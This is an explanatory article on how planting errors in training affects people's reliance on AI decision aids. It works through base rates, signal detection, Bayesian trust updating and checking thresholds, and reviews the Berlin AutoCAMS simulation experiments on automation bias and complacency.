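# Planted Errors in Training People to Rely on AI: How Often to Stage Failures, and How the Rate Distorts Trust

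## Why trainers plant errors, and what the planted rate can distort

A planted error is a failure or false target that trainers or managers deliberately insert into a task, either to test whether people notice it or to teach them to notice. Security managers mix images of weapons in with real baggage scans, companies send staff fake scam emails, and instructors who train people to use artificial intelligence (AI) include some AI outputs they know are wrong. The aim is to stop people from accepting whatever a machine gives them. But planted errors also shape how often trainees expect failures, and training usually contains far more failures than real work does.

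A staff officer, who prepares plans for a commander, might take a week-long course with an AI planning aid. In each exercise the aid produces a route and a supply schedule for a convoy, and the officer either signs the plan or sends it back. The instructors have planted errors in one plan in five. In one, the fuel figures assume a lighter truck than the unit owns; in another, the route crosses a bridge too weak for the load. By Friday the officer has reviewed fifty plans, ten of them bad, and has got into the habit of opening the source tables behind every one. On Monday she starts work in a real headquarters, where the same aid is wrong about once in a hundred plans. If she keeps the habit, she will catch many of the errors but spend a good part of her time rechecking correct plans. If she drops it after a few weeks without a bad plan, the course may have achieved very little.

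The instructors had a good reason to plant errors in the plans. At the aid's real failure rate, a trainee who worked through fifty plans would have about a 60 per cent chance of finishing the course without ever seeing the aid fail.

### Relying too much and too little

A decision aid is any system, AI or otherwise, that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation to accept or reject. The convoy planner is one, and so is a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. An officer who signs the plan with the weak bridge is overrelying on the planner, and one who sends back a sound plan is underrelying on it. It makes sense to count needless checking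 as underreliance too. An officer who spends forty minutes recalculating correct fuel figures before signing has underrelied on the aid, even though she accepted its advice. Whether a check was needless depends on what she could have known beforehand, so a check that finds no error may still have been worth making.

These definitions compare the advice with the final decision and ignore what the officer would have done alone. If she would have chosen the same weak bridge when planning the convoy herself, her signature still counts as overreliance, even though the aid changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and contrast it with a newer approach, in which people decide before seeing the advice and researchers count only the cases where the advice differed from that first decision. The newer approach better isolates the advice's influence, but the traditional one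 fits the officer's job more closely because her plans arrive ready-made and she has no earlier decision to compare.

Overreliance leads to two kinds of mistake, and a trainer has to plant them differently. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid gave no alert. For example, the planner normally flags weak bridges, but this time it flags nothing, and the officer never looks at the bridge. A commission error means following wrong advice, as when the planner recommends the bridge and the officer signs even though the map on her desk shows the weight limit. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces both to automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on an automated aid. A course that plants only bad recommendations gives trainees no practice with missing alerts.

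Complacency is harder to identify, because it is a pattern of checking, which a single bad decision does not establish. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most definitions require that a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some proper standard demands, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only after an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues regard as somewhat circular, because the definition then includes the outcome it should help to explain. The alternative is to compare how often someone checks with how often they should, so that complacency means checking an aid less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

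So the same behaviour can be complacent in one place and sensible in another. Opening the source tables for one plan in ten would be careless on the course, where one plan in five is bad. In the headquarters, whether it is about right depends on how much harm a bad plan does and how long a check takes. Merritt and colleagues note that an operator with several jobs may be acting rationally when they shift attention from a reliable aid to work that nobody else is doing. A trainer who sees the officer checking less than she did on the course therefore can't conclude from that alone that she is complacent.

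How much underreliance matters depends on the officer's goal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe increasingly demanding standards for people who oversee AI systems. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to intervene on bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Planted errors train error detection. A course can improve error detection and still make synergy worse if its graduates catch more bad plans but also spoil or delay more good ones.

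### What trainees learn from a planted error

The injection rate is the share of cases in training, or in a drill, that contain a planted error. The operational error rate is the share of cases in real use in which the aid is wrong. For the staff officer, the injection rate is 20 per cent and the operational error rate is 1 per cent. If she leaves the course expecting the aid to fail close to one time in five, she has a base-rate distortion, which is a false expectation of how often the aid errs, learned from an injection rate that differs from the operational error rate. The name comes from "base rate", which Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, define for tasks of this kind as how often a person meets the thing they are looking for relative to the things they might mistake for it.

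Besides how often the aid fails, the ten bad plans could have taught her that it can fail at all. That matters to someone who has only seen it work, and in principle a single memorable failure is enough to teach it. The plans could also have taught her what the aid's failures look like, for example that the fuel figures go wrong when the vehicle type is unusual, or that the bridge data are out of date for one province. To learn this she needs examples, probably a fair number of them, that resemble the errors the aid really makes. If the instructors plant crude mistakes and the aid's real mistakes are subtle, she learns to look for the wrong thing. Lowering the injection rate would not fix this, because the fault is in the choice of errors.

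A high injection rate still teaches trainees that the aid can fail, and in a course of fixed length it gives them more failures from which to learn what a failure looks like. It distorts only their sense of how often the aid fails. A week of training at 1 per cent would convey the true frequency but give almost no practice at recognising failures. Raising the rate to 20 per cent would give plenty of practice but make the aid seem less reliable than it is. An instructor might try to correct that impression by telling trainees outright that the course contains far more errors than the job will. Experiments are needed to show whether people who have just seen ten failures in fifty plans then behave as though they believe it.

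### Skill and suspicion

Suppose the officer catches more bad plans after the course than before. She may have become better at telling bad plans from good ones, or she may object to more plans of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these possibilities. The "signal" is whatever the person is trying to detect. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI and treats an error in the system's output as the signal. For the officer, the signal is a bad plan, and good plans are the background she has to pick it out from.

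Every plan leaves her with some impression that something is off. Bad plans leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because odd terrain can make a sound plan look odd and some bad plans look tidy. Sensitivity is how well she tells bad plans from good ones, regardless of how ready she is to object. In the theory, it is the distance between the average impressions that bad and good plans make. Her criterion is how strong the impression must be before she sends a plan back, so if her criterion is low, a slight doubt is enough.

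Each decision then falls into one of four cells.

| | The officer objects | The officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is wrong** | Hit: she catches the error | Miss: she overrelies on the aid |
| **The plan is right** | False alarm: she underrelies on the aid | Correct acceptance: she signs a sound plan |

Labels differ from paper to paper, so readers can easily mix up the cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses plainer names for the same four outcomes: a hit is a "corrective override", a miss is "detrimental adherence", a false alarm is a "detrimental override", and a correct acceptance is "correct adherence". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so following good advice is a hit and following bad advice is a false alarm. A high false-alarm rate in that paper therefore means gullibility, whereas in the table above it means excessive suspicion.

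Lowering the criterion moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. The officer catches more bad plans and rejects more good ones, but her ability to tell them apart does not change. To see how this can mislead an instructor, suppose she judges 100 bad plans and 100 good ones before the course, and another 100 of each afterwards.

| | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
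|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Afterwards, if she is only more suspicious | 84 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Afterwards, if she is more skilled | 84 | 7 | 2.5 |

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula assumes that impressions of good plans and impressions of bad plans are equally spread out. An instructor who counted only the bad plans caught would see the same rise, from 50 to 84, for the suspicious officer and the skilled one, and could not tell which had become better at distinguishing good plans from bad.

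Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this complaint about research on vigilance, the study of people who watch for rare events over long periods. A detection rate can change because sensitivity changed or because the criterion did, and nobody can tell which without the false-alarm rate. They add that when people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, a growing reluctance to object can't noticeably lower that rate, so it looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. This problem applies to someone who already signs nearly every plan. A useful test of the officer needs plenty of sound plans as well as bad ones, and a record of what she did with both.

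Suspicion and skill are partly linked in practice. A suspicious officer opens the source tables, which let her tell a bad plan from a good one more reliably than the summary page does. Her measured sensitivity rises because she has more evidence, though she may be no better at spotting a bad plan from the same evidence. Checking the source tables also takes time, which neither table records. An assessment that left out the time spent on each plan would miss most of the underreliance in a person who rechecks everything and rejects only what is wrong.

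The criterion also explains why a false expectation about how often errors occur is harmful. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which the best place for the criterion depends on how common the targets are, how good or bad each outcome is, and how closely targets resemble everything else. Anyone who misjudges one of these will put the criterion in the wrong place. The officer is right to object on fairly slight evidence on the course, where one plan in five is bad. The same readiness to object is too great at headquarters, where one plan in a hundred is bad, if missed errors and needless objections have the same consequences as on the course. But the consequences may differ, because a missed error at headquarters could send a convoy onto a bridge that collapses and kill people, while one in a classroom only loses the officer a mark.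 Higher stakes justify a lower criterion even when errors are rare. The gap between 20 per cent and 1 per cent therefore shows the direction of the distortion, but the amount of harm depends on the balance between errors caught and good plans needlessly held up.

A second difficulty would remain even if the instructors matched the two rates exactly. The officer knows that she is on a course and that somebody is probably trying to catch her out. She may check every plan more carefully than she ever would the fortieth plan of an ordinary week, and her score then measures what she can do when she expects a trap. Even if she knows exactly how often the aid fails in real use, she could behave differently once she thinks no one is testing her. Planting the errors secretly in the headquarters instead avoids this only until the staff suspect a drill. Some will then assume that an odd-looking plan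 is the instructors' work and respond as if it were a drill, when the error may be real.

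## A worked calculation for an aid that errs once in a hundred cases

The convoy planner gets one plan in a hundred wrong, but the officer saw it get one in five wrong during the course. Some arithmetic shows why the instructors had to raise the rate and how far the higher rate would mislead even a perfectly logical trainee.

### How long it takes to meet a failure

Suppose an aid errs in a share e of cases and each case is independent of the rest. The chance that n cases contain no error is (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. Solving 1 − (1 − e)^n = 0.95 for n gives the number of cases a course needs for a 95 per cent chance of including an error.

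| Share of cases with an error | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one error | Cases for a 95% chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,700 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,570 |
| 20% | 14 | about 75 |

The officer reviews ten plans a day. At the planner's real error rate of 1 per cent, she would need six weeks to be nearly sure of seeing one failure, and more than seven months to be nearly sure of seeing ten. At 20 per cent, she would need a day and a half for one and about a week and a half for ten. Instructors who place the errors by hand can shorten this further by guaranteeing ten bad plans in fifty.

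Real failures are often not independent, which makes the wait less predictable. If most of the planner's mistakes come from out-of-date bridge data in one province, an officer who never plans a route there could go years without seeing a mistake.

Fifty plans are too few to teach an officer how often the planner really fails, so raising the failure rate in training does not sacrifice that lesson. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that after n cases without a complication, with n above 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. An officer who finishes fifty plans without a failure can therefore rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. Her record is consistent with an aid that fails once in a thousand plans or once in twenty, so someone will have to tell her the planner's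 real error rate if she is to know it on her first day at headquarters. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a mathematical treatment of the time AI saves, uses the same calculation to work out how many AI drafts a firm must audit, and find clean, before it can safely stop checking them. For a tolerable error rate of 1 per cent, the answer is again 299.

### What an ideal learner concludes from forty plans

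Suppose a shorter course has forty plans, eight of them bad, and a trainee treats those forty as a fair sample of the planner's work. All the figures that follow depend on the trainee treating the plans this way, an assumption we drop at the end of the section.

A Beta distribution can represent her belief about the error rate. It is a curve over all rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and its shape depends on two counts, a for errors and b for correct plans. The rate she expects is a/(a + b). If every rate seems equally likely to her at the start, both counts are 1. Each bad plan adds one to a, and each good plan adds one to b. After the course a is 9 and b is 33, so she expects the planner to be wrong in 9/42 of cases, or 21.4 per cent. This is slightly above the 20 per cent she saw in the course because her starting belief, which was centred on 50 per cent, still has a little weight.

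At headquarters she sees errors at the true rate of 1 per cent. After m more plans her expected rate is (9 + 0.01m)/(42 + m). It drops below 10 per cent after 54 plans and below 5 per cent after 173, which is about three and a half weeks of work. Getting below 2 per cent takes more than 800 plans. After a longer course at the same injection rate, her expected rate would take longer to fall, because she would have seen more evidence for the wrong rate. If the course had eighty plans with sixteen bad ones, she would need 323 further plans to get below 5 per cent.

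These waits depend heavily on what she believed beforehand. Suppose she had heard that the planner is right 99 per cent of the time, and gave that report as much weight as a hundred plans of her own. The counts then start at 1 error and 99 correct plans, the course raises her expected error rate to only 6.4 per cent, and 50 plans at headquarters bring it back to 5 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with events that have not yet happened in the available data, warns that different supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice when events are rare, and recommends using whatever one already knows. An instructor can reduce the effect of planted errors on trainees' expectations by describing the planner's record before the first exercise.

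Real people update their trust less regularly than this. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a version of this updating to 39 people who searched for threats with the help of four imperfect drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model let failures and successes carry different weights, and for most participants failures counted for more. In one of the paper's illustrations, a failure has 2.5 times the weight of a success. If the officer weighed the planner's results that way, she would leave the forty-plan course expecting an error rate of 39 per cent and need about 710 plans to get below 5 per cent. Her estimate would eventually settle at about 2.5 per cent, still above the true rate of 1 per cent. This calculation treats reported trust as an estimate of reliability, which is a simplification. Some participants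 also hardly followed the model, including four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

People don't always give failures more weight than successes. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned how far to believe an AI's stated confidence, and they learned most from whichever outcome was more informative. When the AI was underconfident, its correct answers changed their general trust more than its mistakes did.

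The figure of 173 plans also assumes that the officer learns whether each plan was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants without feedback were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones, so they apparently noticed some of the errors. Yet in the final trial they trusted an unhelpful assistant as much as others trusted a helpful one. Even when people do get corrective feedback about an AI, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that it often fails to change their stated beliefs. The ideal learner's 173 plans are therefore probably optimistic for a busy headquarters, where officers hear nothing back when a plan is sound.

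The "hot stove effect" is a bias in which people avoid something after a bad experience and so never collect the evidence that would correct their impression. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias arises even if people merely sample the thing less often. An officer who distrusts the planner and rechecks every plan will see one good plan after another, so her distrust should fade. It may last if she starts planning convoys by hand instead.

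### When a check is worth making

A false belief about the error rate does damage only if it changes what she does. She should check a plan when

p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan is wrong, s is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if she signs a wrong plan, and c is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the average saving from a check. Rearranging gives a threshold: checking pays when p is above c/(s × L).

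Suppose a check takes forty minutes and always finds the error, so s is 1. If fixing a wrong plan takes twenty times as long as a check, or about thirteen hours, the threshold is 5 per cent. At the true error rate of 1 per cent, checking a hundred plans takes 100c and saves 20c, a net loss of 80c, or about 53 hours. If fixing a wrong plan takes 200 times as long as a check, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. The same hundred checks then save 200c, a net saving of 100c for the headquarters.

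| Loss from a wrong plan | Threshold for checking | Officer who believes 21.4% | Officer who knows it is 1% | Cost of the false belief per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4c | 25% | signs unchecked | signs unchecked | none |
| 20c | 5% | checks everything | signs unchecked | 80c |
| 200c | 0.5% | checks everything | checks everything | none |

Base-rate distortion changes the decision to check only when the threshold lies between the true rate and the learned one. For this officer, that means a wrong plan must be about 5 to 100 times as bad as the effort of a check. Within that range, the extra checks are most wasteful when a wrong plan does the least harm. If a wrong plan can kill people, the threshold is probably far below 1 per cent, so she should check whether she uses the true rate or her inflated estimate.

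Trainees can lose just as much by underestimating the error rate. In a course run at the realistic rate, a trainee might never see the planner fail and come to believe that it errs once in a thousand plans. She would then sign every plan unchecked, even when a wrong plan means a loss of 200c, and would give up the gain of 100c per hundred plans from checking.

The time a check takes affects the result as much as the error rate does. *The Checking Problem* (2026) considers what follows if the cost of checking, more than the frequency of errors, limits where regulated firms can use AI tools. Suppose the planner linked each fuel figure to its source, so that a check took four minutes instead of forty. The thirteen hours lost to an error would then equal the time needed for about 200 checks instead of 20. Checking everything would save time at a 1 per cent error rate, and the officer's habit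 from the course would be the right one. A headquarters that can't correct its staff's beliefs may find it easier to make the checks quicker.

When every plan is equally likely to be wrong, the rule leads to checking all of them or none. Papadakis describes a similar rule that W. E. Deming derived for manufacturing, under which a manufacturer should inspect either every part or none, depending on the defect rate and the costs. Deming's rule assumes a stable process under continuous monitoring, and an aid whose software changes every few months may not meet that condition.

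The officer can also choose how long to check. In Lijo's model a checker who keeps looking finds an existing error after κ minutes on average, with diminishing returns, so the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. Overestimating the rate tenfold wastes 1.4κ minutes per case, and underestimating it tenfold wastes 6.7κ, counting the extra missed errors. An officer who expects 21.4 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent loses about 2.1κ per plan, or between ten and eleven minutes if κ is five. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust an AI too little than too much. But those figures apply only when the true error rate is high enough to justify some checking. In the 20c example it isn't, so an officer who trusts the planner too much loses nothing, while a suspicious one wastes time on every check.

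Lijo also tested the idea on an AI reviewer, though the results are no guide to how people behave. The prompt set the costs so that full checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5 per cent. When told that 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four cases. It checked every line when the stated rate was 10 per cent or higher.

The rule leaves out one benefit of checking, which is that the officer learns about the planner's reliability even when a check finds no error. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should inspect the work of AI agents, suggests that as error rates fall, checking serves less to catch frequent errors and more to keep trust calibrated. Some checks below the threshold may therefore be worth making, though an occasional sample would be enough.

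### Suspicious plans and ordinary ones

So far every plan has had the same chance of being wrong. But the officer may have learned on the course that the planner tends to make mistakes with unusual vehicles. Suppose an unusual vehicle appears in 60 per cent of wrong plans and 6 per cent of right ones, so that it is ten times as likely to appear in a wrong plan.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest in odds. If one plan in five is wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 4. The cue multiplies these odds by ten, giving 10 to 4, or a probability of 71 per cent. If one plan in a hundred is wrong, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the cue raises them to 10 to 99, or a probability of 9 per cent. The officer sees the same plan and has learned the same fact about vehicles in both cases, but her conclusion depends on the base rate she assumes.

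With a checking threshold of 5 per cent, she should open the source tables in either case. The false base rate would hurt her only if she sent the plan back without checking it. At 71 per cent, that could be reasonable. At 9 per cent, it would mean rejecting about ten sound plans for every bad one. Doctors face a similar choice, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for it. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one.

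She wastes her time on the ordinary plans. A plan without an unusual vehicle has a 9.6 per cent chance of being wrong if the base rate is 20 per cent, and a 0.4 per cent chance if the base rate is 1 per cent. An officer who still expects the course's rate therefore checks every plan and loses 80c per hundred. One who knows the true rate checks only the six or seven plans in a hundred that involve an unusual vehicle, catches six errors in ten, and comes out about 5c ahead. An instructor can tell whether a course has distorted its trainees' expectations by looking at how they treat ordinary plans.

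### Where the criterion should be

Signal detection theory reaches a similar result for impressions that vary by degree. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion for an observer who knows how common the signal is and what each outcome is worth. The observer works with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the signal were present than if it were absent. With a bad plan as the signal, the officer should object when the ratio is at least

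β = [P(good plan) / P(bad plan)] × [cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed error]

Each cost is the difference in value between the right response and the wrong one. Landy says baggage screeners and radiologists are in a difficult position because their targets are rare, which raises β, but missing one is harmful, which lowers it. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the cutoff corresponding to β as ln β / d′ on the scale of impressions, measured from the midpoint between the average good plan and the average bad one.

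The next table uses a d′ of 1.5, the officer's sensitivity before the course in the earlier example.

| Error rate assumed | Cost of a miss, in needless objections | β | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 43% | 5% |
| 20% | 20 | 0.2 | 97% | 63% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 38% | 3% |

Suppose a miss does as much harm as twenty needless objections, and the officer uses the course's criterion at headquarters. In a hundred plans, one of them bad, she makes about 62 needless objections and almost never misses the bad plan. Her mistakes do as much harm as 63 needless objections. That figure would be 20 if she signed everything, and 16 if she used the best criterion for headquarters. The course's criterion would be the best one there only if misses at headquarters were about 25 times as harmful, relative to needless objections,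 as they were on the course.

Greater skill reduces the damage, because the formula divides by d′. If the course raised her sensitivity to 2.5, the same false belief would lead her to reject 27 per cent of good plans instead of 63. With the correct belief, she would catch 73 per cent of bad plans instead of 38, while rejecting only about 3 per cent of good ones. A high injection rate could therefore offset some of its own harm if the extra failures teach trainees to recognise the aid's mistakes.

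Landy adds that people are bad at choosing the best criterion when one outcome is much more common than the other, but they tend to move it in the right direction. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reviews many studies in which observers grew more reluctant to report a signal over a session, presumably because they were adapting to how rare signals were.

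### A trainee who knows about the planting

All these errors come from treating the course as a fair sample, which an officer has no reason to do if she knows that the instructors planted the bad plans. She can't infer how often the planner fails from the eight bad plans in forty, because the instructors chose that number. She should keep what she learned about what a bad plan looks like, but return to her earlier estimate of the failure rate or use whatever figure the instructors give her.

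Statisticians have a formula for this because they often oversample rare events. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss international conflict data with more than 300,000 entries, each for a pair of countries in a given year. Only 0.34 per cent of the entries were wars. The wars carry much more information than the peaceful entries, so a researcher can collect all the wars and a small random sample of the rest. They advise that collecting more than about two to five peaceful entries per war is seldom worthwhile. The instructors' ratio of four good plans to each bad one falls within that range, although advice for fitting a statistical model may not apply to teaching a person.

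The researcher then has to undo the false base rate:

corrected odds = learned odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

For the plan with the unusual vehicle, the learned odds are 10 to 4. The true prior odds are 1 to 99 and the training odds were 1 to 4, so the correction is to multiply the learned odds by 4/99, or roughly to divide them by 25. This gives odds of 10 to 99, or 9 per cent, which an officer with the right base rate would have reached directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for image classifiers and similar programs that meet a different mix of cases after training.

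The correction requires the true rate, so a trainee who hears only that the course contains "more errors than usual" knows which way to adjust but not how far. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a version of the formula on the assumption that only the base rate changes, so that good and bad cases each look the same in training as in use. King and Zeng likewise require random selection within each group. Instructors who invent errors do not select at random from the planner's real failures. If unusual vehicles appear in most of the planted errors but in few real ones, the factor of ten is wrong as well.

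Even with good planted errors and a known rate, a person may find the correction hard to apply. Elkan points out that a Bayesian classifier learns what each class looks like separately from how common it is, so changing the mix of training cases alters only the estimated base rate. A programmer can replace that one number. The officer may have learned only a habit of opening the source tables on the course, with no separate estimate of the error rate to replace.

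## Life-support simulations: operators who met failures in training

From 2006, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published a series of experiments on habits like the officer's. They taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft cabin with an automated aid, let some of them see the aid fail, and recorded what they checked afterwards. Students who had met a failure were more careful than students who had only heard that failures were possible. The experiments provide good evidence of what exposure does but little evidence of how much of it a course needs, because nobody designed them to compare injection rates.

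### A cabin, an aid and hidden readings

AutoCAMS simulates the air supply of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within a target range until a valve sticks or a sensor breaks. The operator then has to find the cause and order the right repair. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the damaged subsystem by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the alarm stays red and the operator has to look for the cause again.

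The aid raises an alarm when a fault occurs and displays a diagnosis with a recommended remedy. A missed fault can therefore lead to an omission error, and a false diagnosis to a commission error.

An operator can check the aid in either role. Tank levels, gas flows and a graph of each subsystem's recent history show the true state of the cabin. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the software can log everything the operator opens. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses, but the hardest faults also require the operator to try a control action and watch the result. Two smaller jobs take up some of the operator's attention: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that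 appears at random.

The log lets the researchers measure complacency without waiting for a mistake. They list the readings a careful operator would need for each diagnosis and count how many a student opened. Merritt and colleagues' complaint about circular definitions doesn't apply to this measure, because a student can be complacent by it and still get every repair right.

Checking was easier for the students than it is for the officer. They could always tell from the readings whether a diagnosis was correct, and they could do so quickly. In one of the 2012 experiments, students with an aid took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order, including any checks, whereas the officer needs forty minutes to check.

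### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

In its first training experiment, the Berlin group told all 24 participants that the diagnostic aid might fail, and also showed some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later verified the aid's advice more thoroughly. But they opened no more readings than the others while the aid was silent, according to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Apparently, they had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still assumed that it would alert them when something was wrong.

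That result came from an exploratory analysis, so in 2008 Bahner and colleagues ran the experiment the other way round. They trained 24 students on ten system faults and warned all of them that the aid could fail. The aid caught all ten faults for half the students and missed two for the other half, although every diagnosis it gave was correct. The students wrote down each fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute training unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. Without that feedback, a student could have overlooked both planted misses and learned nothing from them.

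The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
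| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

For the last two rows, Bahner and colleagues report an overall figure and no difference between the groups.

The two failures in training made a very large difference at the first missed fault. The analysis excluded one student who broke the procedure, and the percentages fit two of eleven people in the group that had experienced failures and probably eight of ten in the group that had only been warned. The samples were tiny, but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance.

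The gap had almost closed by the second missed fault. The students who had received only a warning had now seen the aid miss a fault during the test, and they seem to have learned roughly as much from that one failure as the others had from two planted ones. So the training mainly protected people against the first failure after training. How valuable that is depends on how much harm that failure would do and whether the person would find out about it. In AutoCAMS, an overlooked fault soon drives the oxygen or pressure out of range. An officer whose planner fails to flag a weak bridge might find out when it collapses, or never if the convoy takes another road.

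The planted misses did not visibly protect students from the false diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, with nearly equal proportions in each group. Those who rejected it had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49 per cent. But the students who rejected it had not monitored the cabin any more closely while the aid was silent. Checking diagnoses and watching for missed faults therefore seemed to be separate habits, and students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

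Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Muir and Moray (1996) that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. The 2008 experiment had 23 students, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest spread. Still, its results make it hard to believe that two missed alarms lead people to carefully read everything a machine produces.

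Training on one kind of failure might even leave people very vulnerable to another. In a later experiment with a process-control simulation, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults, or failed to detect them. A week later they all worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when they received a wrong diagnosis. A plausible explanation is that people learn to believe an aid's diagnoses when it misses some faults but never misdiagnoses one. The Berlin students who trained on missed faults had also seen eight correct diagnoses and no false ones.

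Across the 45 participants, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) study the same two failures when an aid first fails after performing correctly for a while. They link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The Berlin researchers use "complacency" more broadly, for too little checking of either function, but both groups treat the two failures as separate problems.

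A single injection rate therefore describes a course poorly. If all ten errors in the officer's course were wrong fuel figures and unsuitable routes, the injection rate for missing alerts was zero, and when the planner gives no alert she may trust it as much as she did on the first morning. Any false expectation she acquired may also apply only to certain kinds of error. She could leave the course overestimating how often the fuel figures are wrong and underestimating how often the planner fails to flag a bridge.

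### One early failure, then a run of correct advice

The 2008 experiment ended soon after the failures began, so it couldn't show how long their effect lasts. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied that question with 88 engineering students. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. They then practised with an aid that was always correct, though the experimenters warned them that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

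Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. The aid then gave every student either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row before a final false one. To keep the students from anticipating the end, the experimenters told them all to expect five 30-minute blocks, though nobody worked for more than four.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports the same experiment again, with the same numbers of men and women, the same four groups and identical test statistics, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on early failures. The 2012 paper also contains a separate experiment with 56 other students.

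The number of students who followed the final false diagnosis was small in every group:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final false one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single earlier failure was associated with a drop of more than three-quarters in commission errors. This result is less certain than it looks, because only eleven people made the error. Reichenbach and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 from a chi-squared test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.049 for the same figures. The earlier Berlin work on false diagnoses had results in the same direction, which makes the finding more believable.

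The researchers had expected two feedback loops. In the positive loop, each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks a little less. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort acts as a reward, and the operator checks even less. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and the operator checks more. They expected the negative loop to be much stronger because earlier research had found that one failure could reduce trust considerably.

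The trust ratings were consistent with these results. Among students who worked through all four blocks without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and dropped sharply after the final false diagnosis. Among those who met a failure at the start, trust fell immediately and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered after about twenty but never reached the other group's level. Their second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

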